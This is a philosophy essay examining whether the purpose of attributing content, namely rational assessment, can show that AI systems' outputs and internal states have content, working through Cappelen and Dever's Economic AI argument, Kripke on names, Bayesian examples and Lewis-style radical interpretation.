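# Whether the purpose of attributing content can show that a system's internal states have content

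## What it is for a state to have content

The content of a belief or a sentence is what it is about and how it represents that thing as being. The belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, for example, is about the tower and the city, and it represents the tower as being in the city. The sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris" has the same content. Philosophers often specify content by giving the conditions under which the belief or sentence would be true, in this case that the tower is in Paris. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever (2021) compare the sentence with a sock, which is not about anything and which it makes no sense to call true or false. Philosophers call the property of being about something aboutness, representation or, since Franz Brentano's work in the nineteenth century, intentionality.

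A belief is a state of a person, distinct from both what it is about and its content. Suppose someone in Oslo believes that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. The belief is in Oslo with the believer, while the tower it is about is in Paris. The belief's content is that the tower is in Rome, and it has this content even though the tower is not there, which is why we can call the belief false. Two people with different brains can believe the same thing, and one person can hope on Monday for what she believes on Tuesday. Many philosophers call this shared content a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Meaning* (2010) introduces propositions as the things that sentences express and that people believe.

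Two states can concern the same objects and still differ in content. In an example of W. V. Quine's, the animals that have hearts are exactly the animals that have kidneys. "Animals with hearts have hearts" and "animals with hearts have kidneys" are therefore both true of the same animals. But someone could believe the first and have no opinion about kidneys, so the contents differ.

People often credit things with content, and philosophers call this attribution. Someone who remarks that a calculator "says" that 87 × 9 = 783 attributes a content to it. Whether the calculator has that content is a separate question. Cappelen and Dever invent a sceptic named Alfred who thinks that all such talk about calculators and artificial intelligence is convenient but strictly false. They do not claim to have refuted him.

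### Three questions about content

In another of their invented cases, Lucie applies for a mortgage. The bank's program, SmartCredit, is a neural network, a large array of simple mathematical units joined by connections whose strengths change during training. It assigns Lucie the number 550, and the bank turns her down. When she asks what the number means, the bank replies that it is a credit score and represents how creditworthy she is.

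Then she asks what makes it mean that. The bank says programmers trained the network on millions of old cases, each scored by a human credit assessor. The network adjusted its connections until its outputs came close to the assessors' scores. With other training data, the same program could have learned to predict people's favourite films. Lucie looks at the calculations and finds nothing in them about credit. She points to one unit in the middle of the network, whose output begins with 13,483, and asks what that number means. The bank insists that it doesn't mean anything by itself.

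Lucie has asked which content the 550 has, what gives it that content, and a question about the 13,483 whose answer might be that it has no content. In philosophy, semantics says which contents expressions have, and metasemantics says what gives them those contents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the difference between describing a community's table manners and explaining what makes those manners the ones in force there. It separately defines a "theory of meaningfulness" as an account of the conditions under which a sentence has any meaning at all. The verificationists held such a theory, on which a sentence is meaningful only if experience could show it to be true or false. Someone could accept that theory without knowing what a given sentence means.

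### Metasemantics and the name "Aristotle"

The name "Aristotle" refers to a Greek philosopher who died more than two thousand years ago. No living speaker has met him or can point to him. What makes the name refer to him when someone uses it today?

Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell held that a speaker associates a name such as "Aristotle" with a description, such as "the pupil of Plato who taught Alexander the Great", and that the name refers to whoever uniquely fits it. This view long seemed inevitable. Later writers loosened it so that the bearer need only fit most of a cluster of descriptions. *The Fruits of the Causal Theory of Reference* (2023) distinguishes a strong version, on which the description gives the name's meaning and also fixes its bearer, from a weak version, on which it only fixes the bearer.

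Saul Kripke attacked both in lectures at Princeton in January 1970, later published as *Naming and Necessity*. If "Aristotle" meant "the man who taught Alexander", then "Aristotle taught Alexander" would be a tautology, but it isn't, since historians could discover that he didn't teach Alexander. A defender might fall back on the weak version, against which Kripke gave an example about the logician Kurt Gödel. Most people who have heard of Gödel know only that he proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had actually done the work and that Gödel had got hold of the manuscript. On the description view, these people would be referring to Schmidt when they said "Gödel". Kripke thought it obvious that they would be referring to Gödel and have a false belief about him. Switching to the description "the man to whom people attribute the proof" doesn't help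 much, because people can't attribute a proof to Gödel until something else determines whom they are talking about.

In Kripke's own picture, someone first gives a thing a name by pointing to it or describing it. Other people pick up the name in conversation and pass it on, each intending to use it for the same thing as the person they heard it from. A speaker at the far end of this chain refers to the thing originally named, even if she knows almost nothing about it and has forgotten where she heard the name. "Aristotle" refers to Aristotle because our use of the name goes back to him through such a chain.

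Not every causal chain will do. A man who hears of Napoleon and likes the name enough to give it to his pet aardvark has a historical connection to the emperor, but he is not talking about the emperor when he calls the aardvark. Kripke said openly that he was offering a better picture and had no full set of conditions for reference. His evidence, moreover, consists of judgments about how we use names. Cappelen and Dever (2024), in *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, conclude from this that metasemantic facts are contingent. Had speakers ignored the history of their names and cared only about who fits the descriptions, a description theory would have been true of their language. (Why causal history fixes reference in ours, when descriptions might have done so, is a question for what they call meta-metasemantics.)

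Metasemantics doesn't explain how we find out what people mean, since we understand "Aristotle was fond of dogs" without tracing the chain of uses. But it does bear on whether something has content at all, as another of Cappelen and Dever's stories illustrates. Alex claims that his pet rock is saying that it's snowing. Beth goes through the available theories and points out that the rock has no beliefs or intentions, takes part in no conventions, and stands in no chain of uses. Alex answers that rocks get their contents in their own way, through the position of their quartz crystals. Cappelen and Dever find this unconvincing, since not just any collection of properties can give rise to content. But they agree with Alex that something very unlike us might get its contents in a very different way, so a search through theories built for humans cannot settle every case.

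### The content of outputs and the content of internal states

Kripke's account of how names refer assumes that speakers already have mental states with content. Each speaker in the chain intends to keep the name's reference, and an intention is itself a state with content. Metasemantics therefore has to explain both how words get their contents and how mental states get theirs, and it is an open question how far one can be explained without the other.

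The corresponding distinction in machines is between outputs and internal states. An output is whatever a system delivers to its users, such as a text, a credit score, or the classification of a tumour as malignant. An internal state is a condition of the system itself, such as the pattern of activity across SmartCredit's units while it processes Lucie's file. In their book, Cappelen and Dever concentrate on outputs and leave internal states that never appear in outputs for later, as part of the harder work.

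Even the claim that a system's outputs have content needs an argument. Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, recalls Hilary Putnam's ant, which happens to trace the words "Nero played while Rome burned" as it crawls across a beach, but has not used the sentence. Similarly, Cappelen and Dever warn that a program can print "Lucie is high risk" without its output meaning that Lucie is high risk.

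Grindrod asks whether large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are more like the ant or ordinary speakers. Engineers train such a model mainly by having it predict missing words in large amounts of text. Grindrod first applies a theory of mental content that requires a causal link between a state and the things it represents. The theory also requires the system to have a function that concerns the world, as a frog's eyes, brain and tongue have the function of catching flies. Word prediction seems to concern only words, since a model could presumably do it just as well for an invented language in which no expression referred to anything. Grindrod concludes that this training alone does not plausibly give a model states with mental content.

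Grindrod thinks a language model's text is meaningful because words have meanings before any particular person or system uses them. A schoolchild can use the name "Aristotle" without building her own connection to ancient Greece because her community maintains one. Grindrod borrows the philosopher Gareth Evans's distinction between producers of a naming practice, who deal directly with the named thing and add to what people know of it, and consumers, who draw on information already in circulation. Everyone alive today is a consumer of "Aristotle". On this account, a language model is always a consumer. Its sentences can mean what English sentences mean even if nothing inside it has content in the way a belief does.

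Grindrod's argument is weakest in its treatment of intention. Evans thought that a speaker must show an intention to join a particular naming practice, and Grindrod leaves this requirement out. Yet many people have been called Aristotle, and something has to settle which of them a given use of the name refers to. Grindrod suggests that the surrounding conversation could do this. If he is wrong and an intention is required, then text is meaningful only if there is a contentful state somewhere behind it. The existence of that state would have to be shown, because a fluent paragraph is not enough to establish that the system that produced it has internal states with content.

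### Assigned and original content

A fuel gauge has a kind of content. The needle's halfway position means "half full" because an engineer marked the dial that way and drivers read it accordingly. A float in the tank normally makes the needle track the fuel level, but if the needle sticks at halfway while the tank empties, it still means "half full" and misleads the driver. Similarly, if a map's publisher had used blue lines for roads instead of rivers, the same lines would have represented roads. Content of this kind is assigned, meaning that a thing has it because its makers or users treat it as having it.

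Beliefs do not seem to work like that. A hermit who believes that the river is rising has a belief about the river, whether or not anyone ever comes by to interpret him. There is also a threat of regress. If every state got its content from someone's treating it as having that content, the interpreter's own thoughts would need a further interpreter, and so on without end. Content that a thing has in its own right is original content. It may still depend on facts outside the thing, such as the hermit's having seen the river. (The contrast is less sharp for interpretationists, who hold that to have beliefs and desires is to be best interpreted as having them.)

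Grindrod reports that Lederman and Mahowald distinguish basic from derived meaning and stipulate that only words produced by agents with beliefs, desires and intentions have basic meaning. Grindrod does not adopt this stipulation, because he wants to allow that a system could lack all three and still use words meaningfully in its own right.

A machine's internal states can also have assigned content. If an engineer labels a memory cell "cabin temperature", the cell has that content in the same way the needle does.

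We attribute contents to one another for a purpose. For example, if we know that a driver believes the bridge is down and wants to get home, we can judge whether it was sensible of her to turn round. Cappelen and Dever argue that this purpose can guide the theory of content, and that it can justify attributing contents to an AI system that neither acts nor changes its beliefs as humans do. But drivers also have a good purpose in reading a fuel gauge, and the gauge still has only assigned content. Can the purpose of attributing content show that a system's internal states really have content, or only that it is useful for us to treat them as if they did?

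## Cappelen and Dever's argument from the point of content

When Beth objected that no existing theory of content applies to Alex's pet rock, he replied that the quartz crystals on its upper left make it say that it's snowing. Cappelen and Dever can't dismiss his reply just because it departs from the human theories, since they want to leave room for doing that. One of their examples is GPT-3, a language model trained largely on web pages from an archiving service called Common Crawl. They suggest that GPT-3's sentence "snow is white" might get its content from the way Common Crawl's algorithms extract and store text, and not at all from the conventions of English. They call a theory of this kind an alien metasemantics. If archiving algorithms might give a sentence its content, Alex could reasonably ask why crystals couldn't give his rock its content.

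Cappelen and Dever answer that anyone who proposes an alien metasemantics has an "explanatory debt": they must explain why it is a theory of content at all. Alex has merely asserted that a particular feature of the rock produces a particular content. He could as easily have picked the rock's weight, or said that the crystals mean it's raining in Lisbon, and nothing in his theory would count against either. The Common Crawl proposal, which Cappelen and Dever offer only as a possibility, needs the same explanation.

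### Recessions and haircuts

One way to meet this demand is to begin with what content is and ask what could give rise to it. Cappelen and Dever compare this with asking what makes it the case that an economy is in recession. For us, the answer might be high unemployment, stagnant wages and high interest rates. Philosophers say that such facts ground the recession, meaning that the economy is in recession in virtue of them. Creatures with no banks or jobs could still have recessions, on other grounds, but it would make no sense to say that for them a recession is when they all need haircuts. We can rule that out because we know that a recession is some kind of slowdown in economic growth. To find out what grounds a recession among these creatures, we have to find out what economic growth amounts to for them. If they live by barter, a change in their bartering might ground a recession.

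The same procedure disposes of the quartz crystals, provided that content is a matter of truth conditions. Whatever grounds a content must then explain why a state is true in some situations and false in others. Cappelen and Dever think that theories of human content can do this, perhaps by starting from the way people react differently to different kinds of situation. If someone says "snow" when it snows and keeps quiet when it rains, her reactions sort the two kinds of weather, and a theorist can try to extract truth conditions from the sorting. Alex's crystals were on the upper left in July too. (Had they moved whenever it snowed, he would at least have had the beginnings of a case.)

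But this reply to Alex relies on a shared notion of content, and Cappelen and Dever want to allow for systems with alien contents, which humans do not or cannot express. How much trouble this causes depends on how alien the contents are. In one of their examples, average lifespans in a community are falling and nobody knows why. An AI system goes through medical records, weather data, crime reports and much else, and finds a crucial factor in some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. We may have no word for the factor and no way of defining one. Still, the system classifies familiar things, each of them rightly or wrongly. Its outputs have truth conditions even if we can't state them, so we can ask what grounds those truth conditions.

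Other contents could be harder for us to understand. A map-making system that can redesign its own methods might start making maps that mix spatial, temporal and political relations in ways no human could read. GPT-3's outputs, if they mean anything, might express constraints on probabilities and have no truth conditions. Attributing contents like these would be like trying to say whether the bartering creatures are in recession without knowing what a recession is.

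It isn't obvious that there could be contents as strange as that. Eklund, in *AI and Alien Languages*, reserves the word "alien" for languages that differ from ours in structure. He compares a merely untranslatable predicate to Nelson Goodman's invented predicate "grue", which applies to things that are green and observed before a certain future time, or blue and not so observed. "Grue" is odd, but it is a predicate like any other. Eklund believes structurally alien languages are possible, and notes that Cappelen and Dever don't ask whether they are. If he were wrong, and every content had truth conditions, the procedure that worked on the crystals would work everywhere and there would be less need for another.

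### What names are for

Cappelen and Dever suggest that when we don't know what kind of thing an alien content is, we can look at what contents are for. They introduce the idea with names. On Kripke's account, "Aristotle" refers to the man at the start of a causal chain of uses, rather than to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers have in mind. One explanation they sketch is that we use names to pass on information and build up knowledge about distant things that we track only imperfectly, and that names serve this purpose better if a causal chain fixes what they refer to.

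Suppose that one student knows Aristotle only as Alexander's teacher, another knows him only as the author of the *Poetics*, and somebody else actually taught Alexander. If descriptions fixed reference, the students would be talking about different men without realizing it, and they would make mistakes whenever they pooled what they knew. Because the chain of communication fixes reference instead, they are talking about the same man, and what either learns about him is useful to the other.

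This explanation belongs to meta-metasemantics, the theory of why certain facts and not others fix content. Cappelen and Dever offer it only as an example from a field whose many options philosophers have not mapped very thoroughly. It starts with a name that everyone agrees has a reference and explains why one fact about the name's use matters more to that reference than another. In the dispute about the rock, by contrast, Alex and Beth disagreed about whether there was any content to explain. Cappelen and Dever next apply this kind of explanation to a machine whose outputs may or may not have content.

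### The Economic AI

The machine is an imaginary AI system, built to help guide the global economy, that we find very obscure. Somebody proposes that the contents of its outputs are probability distributions on sets of strategies for certain games. In game theory, a strategy is a plan for what a player will do in every situation the game can produce. If a game allowed only the strategies Buy, Sell and Wait, the content of one output might assign 60% to Buy, 30% to Sell and 10% to Wait. By itself, this assignment isn't true or false in the way that "unemployment will rise" is. The percentages could be the chances that somebody will play each strategy, for example, or the proportions in which a player ought to mix them.

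The proposal connects the system with the probability distributions through the simulation games it plays, both internally and with a collection of other game-playing systems, and through the ways major stock market indices typically react to its outputs. Cappelen and Dever suppose that these facts plausibly ground some relation between the system and the distributions, then ask why anyone should think of the distributions as contents.

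They are right to ask, because things often stand in well-grounded relations to abstract objects without representing them. The motion of Mars grounds a relation between Mars and an ellipse, the shape of its orbit, but Mars does not represent the ellipse. Something has to distinguish the Economic AI's relation to its distributions from Mars's relation to its ellipse.

Cappelen and Dever single out the attribution of probability distributions because the distributions can serve the purpose of contents. "The point of contents is to allow for rational assessment of our action," they write, and of our transitions from one content-bearing state to another. Rational assessment is judging an action or a change of state by whether it fits what the agent's states represent and aim at. For example, we judge that a driver who believes the bridge is down was sensible to turn round. The Economic AI doesn't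 act or update beliefs as humans do, but given its design, we are to assess it by how well it guides the economy and how well it configures itself internally to spot opportunities for doing so. Cappelen and Dever suggest that attributing the probability distributions to the system makes the best sense of it as something we can assess on those grounds. The facts about games and stock indices would then give the right metasemantics for the system.

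They make this argument in a single paragraph. Set out in steps, it runs as follows.

1. Contents serve the rational assessment of actions and of transitions between content-bearing states.
2. A story about what grounds a relation between a system and certain items is a story about content if those items can play this role.
3. The role can be generalized to a system that we assess by how well it guides an economy and how well it configures itself to find opportunities for guiding it.
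4. The probability distributions make best sense of the Economic AI as something we assess in this way.
5. So the Economic AI has these probability distributions as contents.

Cappelen and Dever state premise 1 without arguing for it. Elsewhere in the paper they mention other purposes that contents serve, such as explaining actions and letting us change other people's beliefs. In their 2021 book, they tied content to gaining knowledge.

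Most of the argument depends on premise 2. Cappelen and Dever say that a metasemantics "can ground contents, rather than something else" because what it grounds is able to play the right roles. Someone could read this as only a necessary condition, that nothing is a content unless it can play those roles. That would be enough to refute Alex. We can assess his rock, say by how well it holds a door open, but crediting it with the claim that it's snowing doesn't help us assess it. However, a necessary condition can't establish that the Economic AI has contents. Coins have to be portable, but being portable doesn't make something money. Cappelen and Dever need the claim that being able to play those roles is sufficient for being a content, which is what premise 2 states.

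Premise 3 relies on anthropocentric abstraction, their method of removing the merely human details from a theory of content. The human role has two parts, action and changes of belief, which correspond to guiding the economy and internal reconfiguration in the Economic AI. The system's engineers set the standard of assessment through its design, just as an engineer decided what the needle of a fuel gauge should show. But we can also judge a water pump by how well it does what its designers built it to do, and we don't need to attribute contents to it to do so. A defender of premise 3 therefore has to explain why assessing the Economic AI is more like assessing a driver than like assessing a pump.

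Premise 4 is comparative, because an attribution makes best sense of a system only if it makes better sense of it than the alternatives do. Cappelen and Dever don't list the alternatives. A rival theorist might hold that the outputs are forecasts of growth and unemployment, and get this content from the economic data the engineers trained the system on. Alfred, the sceptic about machine content, might hold that the outputs have no content and are signals the engineers tuned until they had good effects. Do Cappelen and Dever have to show only that their attribution makes better sense of the system than the rival theorist's, or also that it makes better sense than Alfred's account?

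### Selecting a theory and showing that there is content

There are two ways to read the argument, and they give different answers. On the first, the selection reading, everyone already grants that the Economic AI's outputs have some content, and we use the argument to choose among theories of that content. The distributions need only make better sense of the system than the growth forecasts do. The conclusion is then that if the outputs have content, the games and the stock indices fix it.

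On the existence reading, the argument is meant to show that the outputs have content, without assuming it. Alfred's description, which covers the system's inputs, its calculations and their effects on the economy without mentioning content, is now one of the alternatives. The distributions have to make better sense of the system than that description does.

Much in Cappelen and Dever's work favours the selection reading. When they explain why a causal chain fixes the reference of "Aristotle", they assume that the name refers. When they discuss GPT-3's metasemantics, they suppose that its output has some content. They end the passage on the Economic AI by saying which metasemantics is right for it, as one would after choosing from several. Their book had also used meta-metasemantics as a guide to which adaptation of a theory of human content would be best for AI systems. A review of the book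 in the *Philosophical Quarterly* describes it as building on the premise that AI outputs seem to have the same contents as the corresponding human texts, and as asking how the outputs come to have them.

However, the selection reading fits poorly with the problem that led to the example. Alex needed to give a reason to believe that his theory of rocks was about content at all, and Cappelen and Dever introduce the Economic AI to show how someone could give such a reason. They grant only that some relation holds between the distributions and the system, and ask why we should think of the distributions as contents. If they also assumed that the outputs had content, their answer would satisfy only people who already believed that the outputs did. The paper supports both readings, and Cappelen and Dever do not distinguish between them.

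The difference matters because the two readings require different evidence. Suppose the system's guidance goes wrong exactly when real traders stop behaving like the players in its simulations, and its errors have no other pattern. This would give us some reason to interpret its states as representing distributions over strategies rather than forecasts of growth, since the distributions would help us say what the system had got wrong. Alfred could accept this finding and keep his view. He would say that the engineers tuned the system in one environment and that the environment has changed, as a pump might fail when somebody moves it to a colder place. To answer him, Cappelen and Dever would have to show that we can't assess the system properly unless we attribute contents to it.

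Eklund describes a sceptic who would still say that we may speak as if AI systems employ contents, but perhaps it is just convenient for us to treat them as though they do. He himself assumes that AI systems are genuine language users, and treats whether they really are as a separate question. Cappelen and Dever can make the same assumption on the selection reading, but not on the existence reading, because there it is what they would be trying to prove.

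### How much Cappelen and Dever claim

The numbered argument is more definite than anything Cappelen and Dever assert. They describe much of the paper as exploratory, and they conclude that AI systems in general *could* have alien contents and an alien metasemantics. They call the Economic AI's contents "potential" and add "the suggestion goes" when they say that these contents make best sense of the system. They call the resulting meta-metasemantics a sketch. The Economic AI is also imaginary, so even a successful argument would show only that a machine of this kind would have contents. It would not show whether any existing machine is of this kind.

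They also say where the approach might fail. Perhaps contents are things that explain action and help to manage evidence, and some AI systems do nothing analogous to acting or managing evidence. They accept that we might then eventually conclude that talk of content doesn't apply to those systems, but they would first look for common ground at a higher level of theory.

Cappelen and Dever have since changed their view of existing systems. In this paper, which was online by January 2022, some months before the release of ChatGPT, they say that an AI system plausibly has no beliefs or desires. In *Going Whole Hog*, Cappelen and Dever (2025) defend the claim that sophisticated language models have beliefs, desires, knowledge and intentions. If they are right, we can assess those models much as we assess people, and the generalization in premise 3 matters mainly for machines like the Economic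 AI, which are assumed to lack such states.

### From outputs to internal states

The proposal about the Economic AI gives contents to its outputs. But Cappelen and Dever say that part of the point of content is to let us assess transitions between internal states that have content, so they want us to assess how the system configures itself internally. This would be an assessment of such transitions only if the system's internal states have contents too, and Cappelen and Dever don't say what those contents would be.

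The grounding story for outputs doesn't simply carry over to internal states. Part of it is about how stock market indices react to the outputs, and no index reacts to an internal state except through an output that the state helps produce. The internal simulation games look more promising. If the system contained a table of strategies, with a number beside each that changed after every round, a theorist could try to attribute a probability distribution to the table from the play alone. But the table would be an addition to the example, and the attribution would cover only the table. The system might contain millions of other states like the unit in SmartCredit whose output began with 13,483, and the facts about games and stock indices don't suggest a content for each of them. Cappelen and Dever postponed discussing such states in their book, and they don't supply contents for them here either.

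Resting the argument on outputs rather than internal states is a problem because the contents we use to assess a human action mostly belong to the states behind it. When we judge that the driver was sensible to turn round, we rely on the content of her belief that the bridge is down and of her desire to get home. Turning the car round needn't have any content of its own. The Economic AI guides the economy through its outputs, so they correspond to the driver's turning round, but the proposal gives contents only to the outputs. To assess the system's guidance as we assess her driving, we would need to know what the states that produced the guidance represented.

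## How contents are used to assess action and changes of belief

Cappelen and Dever's first premise was that contents serve to assess whether actions and transitions between content-bearing states are rational. An example gives some reason to accept this premise, but it also raises a problem about which contents the assessment requires.

### Nora's umbrella

Nora is about to walk to work and hasn't yet looked outside. Her credence, or degree of belief, that it will rain is 0.3, and her credence that it will stay dry is 0.7. She also thinks the morning sky is dark with probability 0.9 if rain is coming and 0.2 if it isn't.

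Now she looks out and sees a dark sky. To work out how confident of rain she should be, imagine a hundred mornings that match her credences. It rains on 30 of them, and 27 of those begin with a dark sky. The other 70 stay dry, but 14 of them begin with a dark sky too. That makes 41 dark mornings, and rain follows on 27 of them, or about 66%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer for any hypothesis H and evidence E, where P(H | E) is the probability of H given E:

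P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / [P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H)]

For Nora, this is (0.9 × 0.3) / (0.9 × 0.3 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.27 / 0.41, or about 0.66.

What Nora should do also depends on what she wants. Decision theorists measure this with utilities, numbers that are higher for outcomes a person wants more. Carrying an umbrella has a utility of 2 for Nora whatever the weather, since it keeps her dry but is a nuisance. Going without one has a utility of 10 if it stays dry and −10 if it rains. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. Before Nora looks at the sky, going without has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−10) = 4, which is higher than 2, so she should leave the umbrella. After she looks, its expected utility is 0.34 × 10 + 0.66 × (−10), or about −3.2, so she should take the umbrella.

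Suppose her neighbour starts with the same credences and desires, but confuses the chance of a dark sky given rain with the chance of rain given a dark sky. He sees a dark sky, becomes 90% confident of rain and takes an umbrella. His action fits his beliefs, but he has changed them badly. His wife correctly arrives at 66% but leaves her umbrella at home anyway, so we would criticize her action and not her change of belief.

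To make either criticism, we have to know what these people's states are about. Raising a credence from 0.3 to 0.66 at the sight of a dark sky is the right response if the credence is in rain, but absurd if it is that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. We also have to know whether a state is a belief or a desire. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, points out that an AI system might believe that banks often deny loans to members of some group, or might have this as a goal. If SmartCredit had turned Lucie down, we would want to know whether it had that belief or that goal.

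### Assessing a change of belief and explaining it

If a neuroscientist could trace every event in Nora's brain between her look at the sky and her new credence, and do the same for the neighbour, she could predict that Nora would end up at 0.66 and the neighbour at 0.9. She could explain both changes equally well, but she couldn't tell from those events alone that the neighbour had made a mistake. For that, she would have to know what each of them had learned and what credence it supported.

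The same change can also have a cause that gives no reason for it. A blow to the head might raise Nora's credence in rain from 0.3 to 0.66 before she gets to the window. We could explain how this happened, but we wouldn't call the change reasonable, because she would have no evidence for her new opinion.

Chalmers distinguishes algorithmic interpretability, which aims to find the procedure that an AI system carries out, from representational interpretability, which aims to find what its internal states stand for. Lucie could have worked out SmartCredit's whole procedure from its calculations and still not known whether 550 was a fair response to her file.

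We often use one sentence both to explain and to assess what someone does. "Nora took the umbrella because she thought it would rain" gives both a cause of Nora's action and her reason for it. But Alfred, the sceptic about machine content, can accept a complete causal explanation of what a machine does and still deny that it has any reasons. He would say that the engineers have reasons for wanting the machine to work in one way and not another. So premise 1 is plausible if it means that we have to attribute contents to a system's states in order to assess a change in those states as a response to evidence.

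### Swapping rain and dry weather

But which contents? Take the description of Nora's credences and desires, and exchange "rain" and "dry" wherever they appear.

| | Ordinary reading | Swapped reading |
|---|---|---|
| Credence before looking | rain 0.3, dry 0.7 | dry 0.3, rain 0.7 |
| Probability of a dark sky | 0.9 if rain is coming, 0.2 if it will stay dry | 0.9 if it will stay dry, 0.2 if rain is coming |
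| Utility of going without an umbrella | 10 if dry, −10 if it rains | 10 if it rains, −10 if dry |
| Utility of carrying an umbrella | 2 | 2 |
| Credence after seeing a dark sky | rain 0.66 | dry 0.66 |
| Expected utility of going without, before and after | 4, then −3.2 | 4, then −3.2 |

On the swapped reading, Nora first expects rain and plans to leave the umbrella at home because she loves getting soaked. Then she sees the dark sky and takes it as a sign of dry weather. She picks up the umbrella because she can't bear to walk in dry weather without one.

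This person is very odd but coherent, since her credences add up to 1, she follows Bayes' rule, and she chooses the option with the higher expected utility. Watching her on other mornings wouldn't help us choose between the readings either, because on both she leaves the umbrella behind when the sky is bright, for equally coherent reasons.

If rational assessment were only a check for coherence, we would therefore reach the same verdict whichever contents we attributed to her. We need to attribute some contents to make the check, since we have to know, for example, that two of her credences are in opposite propositions. But we can't learn from the check whether she expects rain or dry weather after seeing the dark sky.

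We can do the same with the Economic AI. Take the output that assigned 60% to Buy, 30% to Sell and 10% to Wait, and exchange "Buy" and "Sell" in everything we say about the system and its aims. The stock indices react to the output just as before and the economy does equally well or badly, so an assessment of how well the system guides the economy gives the same result. If anything makes the 60% belong to Buy, it is the simulation games and the behaviour of the indices, which Cappelen and Dever say are the source of the relation.

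This is a problem for premise 2 of their argument, that a relation to certain items is a matter of content if the items can play the right role in rational assessment. Coherence allows both the original distribution and the swapped one to play that role, but they can't both be the content of the output.

### Charity

The natural reply is that nobody thinks like the swapped Nora. Donald Davidson turned something close to this reply into a principle. He asked how we could interpret a speaker without knowing anything about her language or beliefs, and called this radical interpretation. In *Belief and the basis of meaning* (1974), he argued that an interpreter has to work out what a speaker means and some of what she believes at the same time. If Nora sees the sky and says something in an unknown language, we need some idea of what she believes about the weather to tell what she means, but we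 can't learn her beliefs from her words until we know what the words mean.

Davidson relied on the principle of charity. In Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's account of his later method, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, the interpreter first uses a person's choices to find out which sentences she holds true, without yet knowing what they mean. The interpreter then assigns meanings that make as many of those sentences true as possible. Charity counts against the swapped reading because that reading makes Nora wrong about what dark skies are a sign of.

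A principle that only counts true beliefs is too crude, since people have false beliefs for good reasons. McGinn (1986), in *Radical interpretation and epistemology*, made the more basic objection that requiring interpretation to be charitable in Davidson's way would rule out traditional sceptical worries, such as whether we might all be deceived about the external world. But we can make sense of those worries, so McGinn concluded that we can attribute beliefs without Davidson's principle.

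Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, developed a version of charity that allows for mistakes. He imagined that we know every physical fact about a man called Karl, including how he moves, what light and sound reach him, and the state of every particle in his body, and asked how these facts settle what Karl believes, wants and means. He wasn't asking how a real investigator, who would know far less, could find this out. His answer used six principles. Most are at least partly about language, but two apply to Karl's beliefs and desires whether or not he ever speaks.

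The rationalization principle requires that Karl's beliefs and desires give him good reasons for what he does. Lewis hoped to make this precise with expected utility, so that what Karl does always has an expected utility, given his beliefs and desires, at least as high as that of any other option he has. Both readings of Nora satisfy this principle.

The principle of charity requires that Karl believe and desire what he ought to. Lewis admitted that this means what he ought to in our opinion, and asked, "Better we should go by an opinion we don't hold?" But Karl needn't agree with us about everything. It is enough if a single inductive method, meaning a way of getting from evidence to beliefs, would lead from our evidence to roughly our beliefs and from his evidence to roughly his. Similarly, a single set of basic values should yield roughly our desires when combined with our beliefs, and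 roughly his when combined with his. Lewis said "roughly" because upbringing can change people's inductive methods and basic values too.

Suppose that Nora has lived through the hundred mornings and remembers them. Rain followed 27 of the 41 dark ones. By the inductive method we would use, this record supports the belief that a dark sky is a sign of rain. On the swapped reading, she has seen the same weather and drawn the opposite conclusion. That reading also gives her a wish to get soaked, which is hard to derive from values we share. So Lewis's principle of charity favours the ordinary reading, though it allows for honest mistakes about the weather.

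### Karl in the bubble

Lewis later sketched a swap that is harder to undo than Nora's, and Williams (2016) worked it out in detail in *Representational Scepticism*. Karl sees a pile of banknotes out of reach on the far end of a seesaw. He hits the near end so that the notes fly up and he can catch them. The obvious explanation is that he wants to be rich and believes that hitting the seesaw will make him rich.

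Williams gives another interpretation, on which Karl believes that things behave in the usual ways only within a bubble a few hundred miles across or so, and that everything outside it is wildly different. He wants to be rich in a world like that and doesn't care whether he is rich in a normal one. He gives almost no credence to being in a normal world, so this indifference doesn't affect what he does. These beliefs and desires give him just as good a reason to hit the seesaw.

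When Nora walks out into a shower, she feels the rain. If we grant that what she feels is rain, her experience counts against the swapped reading, which makes her more certain than ever that the weather is dry. But if the bubble is large enough, nothing Karl perceives or does will ever count against the bubble reading. As Williams says, the full argument depends on assumptions about what rational choice is. The original version fails on the theory of choice that Lewis himself preferred, but Williams offers ways to generalize it.

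In his later book *The Metaphysics of Representation*, Williams requires more than coherence. Siantonas (2023) explains in *Knowledge and Content* that, for Williams, the correct interpretation of a person is the one that makes her most rational, which includes having reasonable desires as well as choosing sensibly given her desires. Karl has no evidence that things behave erratically a few hundred miles away, so the bubble reading attributes an unreasonable belief to him. There also seems to be no reason for him to care about money only inside a bubble.

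So Davidson, Lewis and Williams all add standards about which beliefs and desires are good to have. With those standards, rational assessment does distinguish between the readings, but it then relies on much more than the idea that an agent's states should fit together.

### What the interpreter has to know already

We have to know what Nora's evidence is before we can say that it supports rain. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson raise this as an objection to Lewis, whose charity principle says to attribute beliefs that are reasonable in light of someone's evidence. To apply it, an interpreter must already know the content of the evidence and how probable the person thought various hypotheses were, given that evidence, before she got it. The physical facts about Karl include the light that reaches his eyes, but not what he takes it to show.

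The difficulty is clearer if we swap "dark" with "bright" as well as "rain" with "dry", including in Nora's memories of the hundred mornings. She then thinks that a bright sky is a sign of dry weather and remembers a hundred mornings that support this, so her beliefs about the weather are as sensible as ours. We can object that she loves getting soaked and that she takes a dark sky for a bright one, but we can make the second objection only if something already settles that she saw a dark sky.

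Williams avoids this circle by taking the content of perception and choice as given. He calls it "source intentionality" and explains the contents of beliefs and desires in terms of it. This is reasonable in a theory of human belief, since there may well be an independent account of what people see. But anyone using the theory to show that a machine has content would first have to show that its inputs have content.

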